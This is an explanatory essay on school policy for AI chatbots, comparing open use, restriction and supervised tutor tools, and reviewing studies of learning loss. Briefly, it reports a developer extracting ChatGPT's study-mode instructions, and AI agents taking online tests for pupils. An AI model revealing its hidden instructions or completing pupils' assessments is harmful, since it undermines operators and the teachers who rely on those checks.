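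This is a good reason to teach judgement in lessons, as Kannan does by having pupils ask the chatbot to criticise work it helped them draft. It is a much weaker reason to allow unsupervised use for homework, where nobody can see whether a pupil judged the chatbot's answer before copying it.

### The calculator comparison

Kallas, Karpathy and the IB all compare chatbots to calculators. Calculators replaced long multiplication and division on paper and, for older pupils, slide rules and printed tables of logarithms. Many schools at first kept calculators out of maths lessons, and some later allowed simple ones but not more powerful ones.

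Exam boards then reached a lasting compromise by testing pupils both with and without calculators. In England, 16-year-olds sit three GCSE maths papers, the first without a calculator and the other two with one. A school therefore doesn't need to find out whether a pupil used a calculator for her maths homework, because the first paper will show whether she can manage without it.

Supporters of open use want something similar for other subjects, and Denmark has taken a step towards this in English. The government announced a trial for 2026 in which pupils at some high schools get an hour to prepare for their oral exam with any tool they like, then take it with an examiner (AFP, *Danish students to be allowed to use AI for English exams*, 2025). Schools choose whether to take part, and pupils still do sections of the written exam by hand, according to Children Info Bank. But Anders Frikke,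 head of the upper secondary teachers' association, has since asked the government to keep AI out of the preparation for oral exams.

Karpathy also argues that people who learned arithmetic by hand understand what a calculator is doing, so they notice when a mistyped number gives an absurd result. He wants pupils to understand the work they hand to an AI just as well.

The comparison with calculators fails because a chatbot does the reasoning as well as the sums. To solve the ticket problem with a calculator, a pupil has to see that 120 children's tickets would bring in $480, that the school took $100 more than that, and that each adult ticket accounts for $2 of the difference. A chatbot takes the problem exactly as the textbook prints it and returns the answer. Maths teachers could accept calculators because pupils still had to do the reasoning, which was what teachers most wanted older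 pupils to learn.

A philosophy lecturer who used to compare chatbots to calculators has stopped for this reason. In *My AI syllabus policy*, the lecturer now likens them to personal tutors who are available at any hour for $20 a month or less, some of them unscrupulous enough to do the work for you. A pupil who can phone such a tutor needs much more self-control than one with a calculator.

Writing is also harder to test than arithmetic, because a short exam can show whether a pupil can divide but not whether she can research a long essay and rewrite it three times. John Singleton, an economist at the University of Rochester, told Toppo that giving up traditional writing assignments "is too bad, in some ways". Denmark has dealt with this since August 2026 by making upper secondary pupils defend in person any exam paper they wrote at home, Orie reports in *Danish high schoolers will have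 to verbally defend written assignments*.

The history of calculators also partly supports restriction. Schools generally teach arithmetic before they let pupils rely on calculators, and England stopped letting 11-year-olds use them in national maths tests in 2014. Beth Dallman, a chemistry teacher in Washington state, applies the same thinking to generative AI, which she would allow only for pupils aged 13 and over.

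### Testing what pupils can do

A school psychology researcher writing in Fortune (2026) argues that schools should ask whether there is evidence "that learning actually happened", and not only whether pupils cheated. A driving examiner, for example, tests whether the learner can drive, not how she practised. William Liang, a California high school student, wants schools to treat essays the same way. His article *A High School Student Explains How Educators Can Adapt to AI* (2025) proposes that pupils do their major writing under supervision and explain it to a teacher in person, and that schools set less homework.

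Supporters also expect open use to improve relations between teachers and pupils. The school district in Laguna Beach, California, found that under its AI policies, teachers spent their energy on catching cheaters and pupils felt guilty for using AI at all. Its former technology chief, Michael Morrison, called this "the absolute worst culture that I can think of".

The obvious objection is that a test reveals lost learning only after it has happened. A pupil who copies her algebra homework all autumn and fails a test in December has missed the practice that the spring topics depend on, and her teacher has to find time to go back. Many pupils also have little desire to learn algebra, whereas learner drivers usually want to drive.

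Supporters reply that pupils who expect a test will practise differently. Kyle Saunders, a US political science professor, lets students use AI on his online quizzes, then takes some of his exam questions from those quizzes. In *Let's talk course AI policy*, he warns that anyone who hands the quizzes to a chatbot will find out on exam day how well that prepared them. Times Higher Education's *GenAI has not broken assessment, it has exposed it* similarly argues that university students who know they must explain or defend their thinking tend to use AI in ways that support learning.

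Evidence from before chatbots should temper this hope. One Useful Thing's *Post-apocalyptic education* reports that at Rutgers University in New Jersey, doing the homework improved test grades for 86% of students in 2008 but only 45% in 2017, by which time most were copying answers from the internet. They copied even though they knew tests were coming. They were also adults, and a thirteen-year-old is unlikely to plan further ahead than they did.

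The check has to come soon after the homework. If a teacher sets practice on Monday and gives a ten-minute quiz on Friday, a pupil who copied loses only a week of practice. The quiz also has to take place in the classroom, because AI agents can now log in to a school's online system and take a whole test for the pupil, as Mills has warned.

These checks take teachers' time. A five-minute conversation with each pupil in a class of thirty takes two and a half hours. Saunders reserves the right to ask any student to talk him through a paper, but admits that this doesn't scale to a big introductory course. Supporters usually reply that a short written quiz takes much less time than a conversation, and that teachers get back the time they now spend on suspected cheating. But lesson time is still limited. Oscar Tønsberg Hoffmann, who chairs the Danish upper secondary students' association, has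 warned that doing more writing at school must improve learning, "rather than simply moving the work from home to school".

### Rules that only honest pupils obey

Saunders also objects to bans as unfair. Under a ban, he argues, some students still use AI undetected, while those who take the rule seriously compete against them unaided. He calls this "punishing the conscientious". He has the same complaint about milder rules, such as allowing AI for brainstorming but not for drafting, because however precisely he words them, he can't see whether anyone follows them.

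The research behind this argument comes mostly from universities. *Talk is cheap*, by Corbin, Dawson and Liu, criticises policies that tell students how much AI they may use but leave the assessment unchanged. Their example is the "traffic light" scheme, a type that New York proposed for its schools in March 2026. They want teachers to build the check into the task. Future Campus' *AI forces assessment of process* lists some of their suggestions, such as supervising students while they write parts of a take-home essay, or having a tutor sign off a lab report in person.

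Honest students can suffer in other ways too. Pupils told Fortune that they often avoid asking what a teacher allows, because admitting to any AI use could mark them as cheaters. HKU Common Core's *False Positives and Real Anxiety* reports that interviews with 58 university students and 12 teachers found some students had faced penalties for work they had written entirely themselves.

The fairness argument depends on homework counting towards the grade. It often does, and the advantage to AI users can be large. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analysed more than 500,000 grades at one research university. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with more writing and coding tasks, and by more where homework carried greater weight. But if homework earns no marks, pupils who obey a ban get the practice without falling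 behind classmates who break it. So the argument supports taking homework out of the grade at least as strongly as it supports letting pupils use chatbots.

Schools keep other rules they can't enforce. In a survey of nearly 30,000 high school students by Pope's organisation, Challenge Success, 32.7% admitted to copying someone's homework in the past month, close to the 32.8% who had used AI without permission. Few people conclude that schools should allow copying. Carrigan (2026), replying to Corbin and colleagues, argues that stating expectations is useful even when it doesn't solve the problem, because it lets students talk about AI and norms develop.

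That seems right for a school with a reasonable relationship with its pupils, but less so where pupils have mainly learned from the rules to hide what they do, as in Laguna Beach.

### Which pupils, with what disclosure, for what grade

Few supporters of open use want it for pupils of every age. Kallas's programme is for upper secondary pupils, Dallman would start at 13, and the IB suggests that teachers can demonstrate a product when pupils are too young to use it. Most supporters could therefore accept Norway's or Denmark's rules for young children. They mainly disagree with places like Los Angeles, which has applied the same restriction to six-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds.

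They disagree more about disclosure, which Karpathy's plan doesn't require. Eric Cross, a middle school science teacher featured in Edutopia's *8 Classroom AI Policies Developed by Teachers* (2026), labels each task with the level of AI use he accepts and has pupils hand in a note of the tool, the prompt and what they did with the reply. In his sample note, a pupil asks Gemini to explain "homeostasis" for a seventh-grader, then writes her own sentence and adds her own example about body temperature. Cross says that "it's hard to learn about behavior when we push it into hiding". The computer science teacher mrallatta, in *Policy on Generative AI Use*, asks students for both prompts and outputs, then has them defend their ideas aloud and take tests on paper.

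But teachers can't enforce a duty to disclose either. Sina Rismanchian, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told Toppo that in an earlier study of 70 undergraduates, more than half of those his team had watched relying on AI denied it. Saunders tries to deal with this by promising never to penalise disclosure. Laguna Beach has built a tool in which pupils record how they used AI on each assignment, and its surveys suggest that pupils generally use the tool honestly, though a pupil who lies in the tool may well lie in the survey.

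Supporters of open use disagree most about grades. The International Baccalaureate allows AI in graded work, but under its *Statement from the IB about ChatGPT and artificial intelligence*, pupils must credit any text an AI produced, and an essay made up mostly of such text earns few marks, if any. Saunders grades papers written with AI, but they count for 25% of the marks, compared with 55% for exams on paper. A 2023 column in the Taipei Times accepts graded homework done with AI and suggests that an A would then show a kind of conscientiousness, since the student had at least used the AI on every question. Such a grade would be a poor way for parents to find out whether their child understands algebra.

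The University of Sydney separates the two functions most clearly. Its "two-lane approach" divides all assessments into secure ones, which students do under supervision, and open ones, in which they can use any helpful resource. Staff may not ban AI in open assessments, as *Why banning the banning of AI in assessment* explains. A critic of the scheme argues in *The off ramp* that teaching AI skills through open assessments is "terrible pedagogy". Schools would have to be more careful than Sydney, because their pupils are younger and many are still learning skills that undergraduates should already have.

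Leaving homework ungraded removes the reward for copying, but also one of the reasons for doing the work. Reich thinks that grading pupils for completion was always a fragile incentive, and that some assignments were never worth doing. But he warns that if schools give up on homework, "there's just going to be less learning". A teacher who leaves homework unmarked but grades a later quiz on it still gives pupils some reason to do it, and a pupil who used a chatbot to understand the work will do better on the quiz than one who used it just to finish.

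## The case for a supervised tutor in place of an open chatbot

Under open use, a pupil who is stuck on her homework chooses whether to ask a chatbot to explain it or do it for her. Supporters of a supervised tutor don't think a thirteen-year-old should have to make that choice alone. They want schools to provide a tool that explains the work when asked, doesn't give the answer, and lets the teacher see how the pupil used it.

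### How developers turn a chatbot into a tutor

Most tutor-style tools run on the same general models as ordinary chatbots. The quickest way to change a model's behaviour is to add standing instructions, which the program sends to the model before the pupil's messages. They might tell it to ask what the pupil has tried, give one hint at a time and never state the final answer. ChatGPT's study mode began with such instructions, which OpenAI wrote with teachers and learning researchers, according to its *Introducing study mode* (2025). Willison (2025), a software developer, got ChatGPT to print them on launch day, and several different approaches produced the same text.

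A model doesn't always follow its instructions. When OpenAI launched study mode, it accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes" in exchange for being able to change the instructions quickly. OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, still warns that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer.

Developers can also supply the facts of each exercise, so that the model doesn't have to work out the right answer and the pupil's mistake from the chat alone. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025) describes a 2025 trial in which Google and Eedi, a maths platform that hundreds of British secondary schools use, did this with 13- to 15-year-olds. Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and its staff had linked the wrong options to the misconceptions that usually produce them. When a pupil chose a wrong option, the platform sent the model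 the question, her answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, and told it to help her correct her mistake without revealing the answer.

A supervised tutor works best in subjects where teachers can list the usual mistakes in advance. They can't do that for an essay on Macbeth, and the LearnLM Team says its trial offers limited evidence about history or literature. When a tester for Edutopia tried ChatGPT's study mode, the biggest problems came with an argument essay.

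A teacher can also limit the tool to her own course material. eWeek's *Gemini Study Notebooks Are Coming to Google Classroom* notes that pupils can chat with a notebook their teacher has assigned but can't add or edit its sources. That keeps explanations close to the method she taught. For example, a pupil whose class solves equations by substitution is less likely to get an answer that uses matrices.

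Google went further and trained its models to teach. Heymans (2025) writes in *Guided Learning in Gemini* that the company had found better prompting alone "wasn't enough to create a meaningful learning tool". It therefore developed LearnLM, a family of models with extra training in tutoring conversations, and later built those abilities into Gemini.

Other controls are separate from the model. Gemini applies stricter content rules for pupils under 18, according to TechRadar's *Google rolls out Gemini for schools and students*. Khanmigo, the tutor from the US nonprofit Khan Academy, limits how much a pupil can chat each day because Khan Academy found that long sessions tend to become repetitive or stray from schoolwork. Parents, teachers and school administrators can read the chats, and if the moderation software flags one, the system emails an adult connected to the child's account.

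The strictest control is to have a person approve each message. In the Eedi trial, 17 qualified teachers read everything the model drafted before a pupil saw it. They sent 74.4% of the messages unchanged, and when they reviewed the drafts afterwards they found five factual errors in 3,617. These tutors were on call during lessons, but a class teacher can't approve every message for thirty pupils in the evening, so a homework tool has to rely on logs that the teacher reads later.

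Finally, the program can decide when a pupil moves on. Under Eedi's rule, a pupil finished a unit as soon as she answered one question correctly, or after four wrong answers. With four options per question, a pupil who guessed every time but never repeated a wrong guess would finish three units out of four with a correct answer. A stricter tool might require three correct answers in a row on fresh questions, which a guesser would manage about once in 64 attempts. The stricter rule also means more questions for pupils who already understand the topic.

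### The ticket problem with each kind of chatbot

In this invented example, a pupil is working on the ticket problem (120 tickets at $6 for adults and $4 for children, $580 in total sales). Her first equation, a + c = 120, is right, but her second, 6a + 4c = 120, is wrong, and she asks for help.

An open chatbot would typically reply that the second equation should equal the takings, so 6a + 4c = 580. It would then substitute 120 − a for c, reach 2a = 100, and conclude that 50 adults and 70 children came. The explanation is clear and correct, but the pupil can copy all of it.

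If a teacher has noted that pupils often put the number of tickets where the money belongs, a tutor-style tool might ask the pupil what 6a would come to if ten adults came. She works out $60. It might then ask whether 6a + 4c is a number of tickets or an amount of money, and which number in the problem measures the same thing. She changes the 120 to 580 and solves the equations herself. If she types "just tell me the answer", the tool might have her work out that 100 adults and 20 children would bring in $680, then ask whether there were more adults than that or fewer. Once she has finished, it gives her a new problem without hints, about a car park that holds 30 cars and motorbikes with 100 wheels between them.

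A pupil can still get round the tutor by answering "I don't know" to every question, since the hints get smaller and smaller until they add up to the solution. The final problem is therefore important, because it has no hints.

### Study modes and classroom tools in late 2026

In the main chatbots, tutoring is a setting that the user chooses. A ChatGPT user turns study mode on by typing "@study" and turns it off by deleting the word "Study" from the message box. Gemini users click a Guided Learning button, according to Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps*. Claude has had a "Learning" option in its style menu since August 2025, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. Anthropic promotes this mode to universities, and OpenAI also built study mode with college students in mind.

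In some of OpenAI's school and university accounts, an administrator can require study mode, and pupils then can't turn it off. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set "Study hours", during which new chats start in study mode, but the teenager can still turn it off in each chat.

Microsoft has a separate tutor called Study and Learn, for pupils aged 13 and over. The *Study and Learn Agent overview* says that it coaches pupils through writing "without writing for you" and cites the course files they upload. But school pupils can use it only if an administrator has turned on Microsoft's general chatbot, Copilot Chat, which is off for them by default. So a school that wants the tutor has to give pupils the general chatbot too.

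Google has moved fastest into ordinary schoolwork. On 10 August 2026 it opened the Gemini tab in Google Classroom, which many schools use to set assignments, to pupils of all ages. The tab is on by default, but pupils see it only if their school has already given them Gemini or Google's notebook tool, and it stays off in schools that had turned it off (Google, 2026). When pupils ask for help with an assignment, Gemini receives the teacher's instructions and class materials.

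Google is also giving teachers more control. Mennuti (2026), in *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead*, announced versions of Guided Learning that teachers set up from their own materials, with reports on the progress of each pupil and the whole class. Teachers will also be able to lock pupils' screens to Guided Learning during a lesson, if the school has a paid edition of Google's school software and a Chromebook for every pupil. According to Google's *Launch Guide* (2026), school administrators can search pupils' chats, including temporary ones that don't appear in the pupil's own history.

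Some companies sell only to education. MagicSchool, founded by a former Denver school principal, gives teachers AI tools that they can open to their classes. Khanmigo "doesn't just give answers", according to Khan Academy's *For teachers*, but guides pupils to find them.

### Boulder Valley's tutor

On 11 February 2026 the Boulder Valley School District in Colorado announced that it was blocking ChatGPT, the pupil newspaper CHS Warrior Scroll reported. The block covers the district's devices and Wi-Fi networks. Officials said they were concerned about safety because ChatGPT had added group chats that staff couldn't monitor and OpenAI was planning an adult mode. The district wants teachers to use MagicSchool instead, which pupils can use only with a teacher guiding them, according to Government Technology's *Boulder Valley Schools, Colo., Ban ChatGPT for Students*.

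Stephen Kelly, who teaches anatomy at Broomfield High, trained a MagicSchool chatbot over the summer to answer as he would. He calls it "an always-on version of me" and says it gives pupils plenty of help without giving them all the answers. When pupils asked why they shouldn't just use ChatGPT, he said that would be like asking a history teacher for help with anatomy. He also sets up chatbots that play patients, and pupils question them to work out a medical case.

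At Nevin Platt Middle School, Gabrielle Fuqua gave her chatbot the state standards and everything she had taught the class. She told CBS News (*This Colorado school district just banned ChatGPT. Here's what they're doing instead*) that it can find what a pupil missed, perhaps because of a day's absence, and explain it immediately.

These are teachers' impressions of tools they built themselves. Boulder Valley is also a less clear example of the tutor position than it looks. Lynn Gershman, the district's academic services director, told Axios in March that the district had blocked no other chatbots of this kind (*BVSD blocks ChatGPT over new safety concerns*, 2026), so a pupil who wanted a finished answer on a school laptop could presumably still get one from a rival product. The district forbids pupils to use AI to complete graded work, but teachers still receive work that pupils can't explain.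 Sentinel Colorado reported that one pupil handed in a project on brain-eating amoebas that was too complex for the teacher to follow.

Denver took a similar course. Chalkbeat's *Denver schools blocking students’ access to ChatGPT over concerns about group chats* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the district was blocking ChatGPT and offering its 89,000 pupils Gemini and MagicSchool. Gemini fitted the district's monitoring system and privacy rules better than ChatGPT did. By September MagicSchool was the only AI tool the district approved for pupils, and 1,200 teachers had trained on it, according to Common Sense Privacy's promotional article *Why Denver Public Schools Restricted ChatGPT and Scaled Up MagicSchool*.

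### Explanations without the ready answer

Supporters of a supervised tutor think schools could give pupils help and still have them do their own work. A ban leaves a pupil stuck if she has nobody at home to ask, while open use gives her help but also lets her copy finished answers. A tutor would explain the problem to her at nine in the evening and leave her to write the equations herself.

Microsoft's *Study and Learn* argues that since pupils already use AI to study, the question is whether that AI supports learning or just hands over answers. This framing suits a company with a product to offer, but the concern about ready answers has some independent support, including a trial in high school maths that the LearnLM Team cites as evidence that AI without teaching safeguards can harm learning.

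A supervised tutor would also log pupils' first attempts, which teachers don't see when pupils use ordinary chatbots. A teacher can spot a common mistake in the log and reteach the point the next morning, sooner than if she relied on a ban or a Friday quiz. This depends on her having time to read the logs, or on the software summarising them accurately.

The case for a supervised tutor depends on tutor-style tools teaching well. Some districts already use chatbots to give pupils feedback on their work, but Gaines (2026), in *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy to guide*, describes the research on how AI can help pupils as extremely limited.

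### An open chatbot is one tab away

Even if a school supplies a tutor, a pupil at home can still paste a homework problem into ChatGPT on her phone. Supporters can reply that many pupils copy because they are stuck or short of time, and that a good tutor would help those who are stuck. The tutor does much less for a pupil who just wants to finish, because it is slower by design.

The tutor's log is a partial check on homework. If a pupil hands in a perfect worksheet without opening the tutor, her teacher might ask her to explain a line of her work. She may have done it alone or with a parent, so an empty log doesn't by itself prove that she cheated.

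The case for a supervised tutor is stronger in lessons, where a teacher can watch or lock the screens. New York's pilot schools use the maths coach Edia only for practice in class. For homework, schools would probably need to combine a supervised tutor with unaided tests, which would make it more an addition to open use with checks than an alternative.

The complaint that pupils can switch off a study mode applies to ChatGPT on a personal account, where leaving the mode takes a few presses of the backspace key. Supporters can answer that schools can choose a product without this problem, such as one where an administrator has made the mode compulsory, or a tool that a teacher has configured and opened to her class.

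### Many pupils don't use the tutor

Khanmigo is the best-known tutor of this kind. Khan Academy's own figures showed that only about 15% of pupils with access chose to click on it, according to the McGraw Prize, citing The Atlantic. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, said it was "a non-event" for many pupils (Miami Herald, *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*). He compared it to sitting at the back of a class and waiting for pupils to ask for help, which most wouldn't do. A later study also found that middle school pupils rarely used Khanmigo when it was optional, Chalkbeat reported.

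Meyer, in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, concludes that the idea of software that tutors as well as a person is dead because it fell short of its creator's own expectations. Khan rejects that conclusion in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, writing that he isn't walking away and that helping pupils who are currently badly served requires honesty about what doesn't yet work.

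Low use seriously weakens the argument that a tutor will help pupils who have nobody else to ask. Khan says a tutor doesn't necessarily give pupils the motivation to learn or the knowledge to ask a good question, and pupils who are behind are likely to be short of both.

Part of the answer may be to offer help before pupils ask for it. On Eedi, pupils who got the first question in a unit wrong received help automatically, and in the trial some pupils went straight into a chat with a tutor. A teacher can also set aside class time for using the tool. Neither method helps a pupil who never opens her homework, but both deal with Khan's problem of a tutor who sits at the back of the room waiting to be asked.

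Pupils may still dislike being questioned. The teachers who supervised Eedi's AI tutor changed about a quarter of its messages, and 44.3% of those changes adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating the pupil. One teacher said the AI would ask a child who had the right answer to dig deeper into why, when the child just wanted to go. Brookings reports that pupils in Estonia gave their national AI tool a net promoter score of minus 27.5, a measure of whether users would recommend a product. Developers can make a tutor less annoying by having it stop questioning pupils sooner, but pupils then do a little less of the thinking each time.

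Supervision may also put some pupils off. Heymans says learners valued having a safe place to ask any question, and Google designed Guided Learning to be free of judgement. But every child who uses Khanmigo is told that adults can read her chats. A fourteen-year-old who is ashamed of not understanding fractions might prefer a chatbot whose chats her teacher can't read.

### Dependence on the companies

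A district that builds lessons around a company's tutor depends on the company's later decisions. Boulder Valley blocked ChatGPT because of its new features, and Los Angeles abandoned its AI assistant after the supplier went bankrupt. Prices can change too. Anthropic's Claude for Teachers, launched in July 2026 with lesson materials matched to every state's standards, is free "for at least a year", Education Week (2026) reports. OpenAI also has a free version of ChatGPT for teachers, and says its privacy agreements for school districts cover 16 states, with a separate one for California. Teachers who get used to a free tool may later press their district to pay for it.

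The evidence for a tool can also go out of date within months. Google and Eedi ran their trial in May and June 2025 with a version of LearnLM based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but by the time they published, they were advising others to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. A school that buys a tutor because of a trial will usually get a newer model than the one tested. The newer model may well be better, but nobody will have measured its effect on pupils.

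Districts can reduce the risk by choosing AI products carefully and keeping their own copies of what teachers write. A teacher's list of common mistakes in simultaneous equations, for example, will work with any company's model. In November 2026 Shaleen Title, who directs the Parabola Center, spoke to Wintersmith and Rath (2026) about a sample policy to help school communities vet AI products (*New sample policy aims to shape rules for AI use in schools*).

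Vetting wouldn't satisfy those who object to any automated tutor. The Massachusetts Teachers Association, a union of 117,000 educators, has published a campaign kit, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026), that includes a model resolution for a moratorium on AI that pupils use directly. The union calls AI the latest in a long line of education gimmicks from companies that put profit first, and says automated systems can't replace teachers' work with pupils. It would rather see well-funded schools with enough staff.

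Kelly and Fuqua use their chatbots when they can't help in person, so the chatbots don't replace a teacher. The union's worry is more persuasive where a district cuts staff to pay for the tutor, or where a school gives the tutor, and no other help, to the pupils who most need a person.

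## Does open chatbot use reduce what pupils learn?

The arguments for a supervised tutor and for restriction both depend on the assumption that pupils learn less when a chatbot will give them the answer. Researchers have tested this on schoolchildren, undergraduates and paid volunteers. Learners who let the chatbot do the task usually perform worse, or no better, once they can no longer use it, while some who ask it for explanations perform better. There is less evidence on how teenagers use chatbots at home, and the largest studies have conflicting results.

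### A trial in Turkish maths classes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on school pupils. Nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey took part in four 90-minute maths sessions over a semester. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to Stanford's summary, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Pupils practised a set of problems, then took an exam without help.

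The researchers randomly assigned the help that pupils had during practice. A control group had ordinary resources such as the textbook. A second group had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with safeguards. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, teachers contributed to its instructions, and it gave hints instead of answers.

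During practice, the GPT Base group's grades were 48% higher than the control group's, and the GPT Tutor group's were 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group's grades were 17% lower than the control group's. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that he hadn't expected AI to harm learning at all.

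These figures are changes relative to the control group's average grade, not percentage points. If the control group had averaged 30 out of 100 in both the practice and the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and the GPT Tutor group about 68 and 30. The control group's real practice average must have been below about 44, because a 127% rise from anything higher would pass 100. If its exam average was also below 44, a 17% loss would be fewer than eight marks.

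Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice. The difference between the two AI groups supports this, because if screens or the novelty of a chatbot had caused the harm, the GPT Tutor group should have done worse too, but its safeguards removed most of the loss. GPT Tutor combined teachers' guidance with a rule against giving answers, so the trial can't show which of the two protected pupils.

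### Less time on word problems

The Turkish pupils practised in class with a tool the researchers gave them. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) instead looked for signs of AI use in ordinary maths practice. They used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online platform that serves more than four million students a year, from fifth grade to college.

The researchers couldn't tell from the records whether a pupil had a chatbot open, so they compared two kinds of problem. A pupil can paste a word problem, like the one about theatre tickets, into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. Graph problems are harder to hand over because the pupil has to read a plot and move things around on the ALEKS screen. If pupils were using chatbots to skip the work, they should have sped up on word problems but not on graph problems.

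In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high school pupils spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems. The fall was 27% among college students and 9% among middle school pupils. Fifth-graders (aged about 10 or 11) showed no detectable change. For the older groups, average time fell from about four minutes a problem to less than three, according to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*.

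The 31% fall may come from some very short times rather than from every pupil working a third less. Rismanchian and colleagues average the logarithms of the times, which gives very short times a lot of weight. If one problem in eight took twelve seconds instead of four minutes, and nothing else changed, the result would be a fall of about 31%. They suspect something like this happened, with some students spending only seconds on each word problem.

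Pupils might also have become faster for a good reason, such as getting unstuck sooner. To check, the researchers looked at a college placement test on the same platform, which some students take under supervision and others take alone. Time on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems among unsupervised students, but didn't fall among supervised students. If students had become quicker at word problems, they would have been quicker under supervision too.

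Rismanchian and colleagues suggest that older students changed more because they do more of their work alone. By autumn 2025, American fifth-graders using ALEKS hadn't changed how long they spent on word problems, whereas sixteen-year-olds already had. A rule that keeps chatbots from ten-year-olds therefore mostly guards against a future loss.

### What the placement tests show about learning

Students who work faster do not necessarily learn less. To measure learning, Rismanchian and colleagues used supervised placement tests, which many students retake after practising on ALEKS. One question in 30 is an extra that the software picks regardless of how well the student is doing, and the researchers analysed only those questions.

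The result is given in odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A student who gets 70% of questions right has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. In each quarter after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a right answer on a word problem fell by about 2.6% relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, that multiplies the odds by exp(−0.026 × 11), or about 0.75. Odds of 2.33 become 1.75, so the student gets about 64% right instead of 70%.

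The estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds multiplier runs from 0.56 to 0.98, so the 70% could have fallen to between 57% and just under 70%. FutureEd describes a drop from about 80% correct to about 60%, which would cut the odds by more than 60%, from 4 to 1.5, a much larger loss than the paper's model implies.

On the unsupervised version of the test, the odds of a right answer on word problems instead rose by 85% relative to graph problems, which would raise a score of 70% to about 81%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use explains both this rise and the fall on the supervised test, since students would use AI to answer questions when alone and do worse under supervision because they had learned less.

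The rise and the fall could have separate causes, which weakens that argument. If teenagers had become worse at reading for reasons unrelated to AI, they would do worse on supervised word problems, which depend more on reading than graph problems do, but could still use a chatbot to do well when unsupervised. The timing fits the AI explanation better, though, since scores on word and graph problems had followed similar trends before ChatGPT.

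There are other reasons for caution. The learning result rests on 6,698 answers to 66 questions, all from college placement tests, so it doesn't cover younger pupils. The researchers also couldn't link individual students' practice to their later tests. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. The company has an interest in the results, although the finding that students can bypass its exercises is unfavourable to it.

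### Exam scores in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses homework and exam marks for the same school pupils, data that Rismanchian and colleagues lacked. It covers 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of those enrolled in one county in central China. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked the pupils when they had started using generative AI. About 80% had started by then, almost all of them since 2022.

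The researchers followed each pupil's marks for up to 30 months and compared the change after a pupil started using AI with the change among pupils who never did. The two groups had almost identical scores beforehand. Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework marks had risen by 18% and their time on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%.

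Entrance exam scores fell more slowly, because those exams cover several years of work. Pupils who had used AI for two years or more scored 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the high school one.

The losses were concentrated among the 81% of AI users who seemed to be having AI do their homework. These pupils finished much faster than even the quickest non-users, and got about as many answers right as a chatbot would. The other AI users took as long over homework as pupils who didn't use AI, and did about as well in exams.

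If these results are right, they are the strongest evidence that open use harms school pupils. But the loss is enormous, at 1.4 standard deviations, enough to take a pupil from the middle of the class to about the bottom 8%. Strömberg and colleagues point out that averaging marks over many subjects narrows the spread of scores, and that the loss is roughly half as large by the more usual measure for a single subject. That would still leave the pupil behind about three-quarters of her classmates.

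The researchers did not decide who used AI, so something else may have happened to pupils at the same time. For example, a pupil who was losing interest in school might both start copying and stop revising. Strömberg and colleagues answer this objection fairly well by pointing out that falls of 20% were extremely rare among pupils without AI, even in 2022 and 2023, when most pupils had not yet started using it.

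The starting dates are a weaker point because pupils reported them from memory. Teachers told them to check when they had registered for each tool, but nobody knows how many did. All the data also come from a single county where classes have 50 to 60 pupils and one exam decides who goes to college. Until researchers elsewhere find something similar, the direction of the result deserves more trust than its size.

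The loss also shrank over time. Five months after starting, AI users were about 25% behind in early 2023 but about 16% behind by June 2025. Pupils or teachers may have been adapting.

### No clear fall in American test scores

If American pupils had lost as much as those in the Chinese county, test scores should have fallen in the places where they used chatbots most. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) looks for such a fall. Nobody records how much of a town's ChatGPT use is for schoolwork, so the paper uses the summer drop in interest as a proxy. In 2023 and 2024, American interest in ChatGPT dropped when schools closed, and school-year activity ran more than 50% above the summer level. Schoolwork presumably made up more of the use in places where the drop was bigger.

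The author measured the dip with Google searches for "chatgpt" and checked them against web traffic in 15 states, where the two moved closely together. The author then examined whether pupils did better or worse than usual where the dip was larger, using data from dozens of state exams and the two main college entrance tests, the SAT and ACT.

The author found almost no link between the school-year excess and pupils' results. Where the excess was ten percentage points larger, the share of high school pupils meeting the standard was higher by about 0.05 points in maths, 0.03 in English and 0.13 in science, differences small enough to be chance. Some results for single grades stand out, but they point in both directions. After adjusting for local differences, for example, English results were slightly worse in 11th grade and science results slightly better in 12th. The SAT estimates are all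 negative, and they rest on too few observations to rule out a real effect.

Regional averages can hide effects on individual pupils. If 50% of pupils in one city and 55% in another used chatbots to avoid work, and this made each of them six percentage points less likely to pass, the two cities' pass rates would differ by only 0.3 points. Averages also don't show which pupils used AI, so losses for some could cancel gains for others. The author checked the top and bottom of the range of results separately and found no sign of such cancelling.

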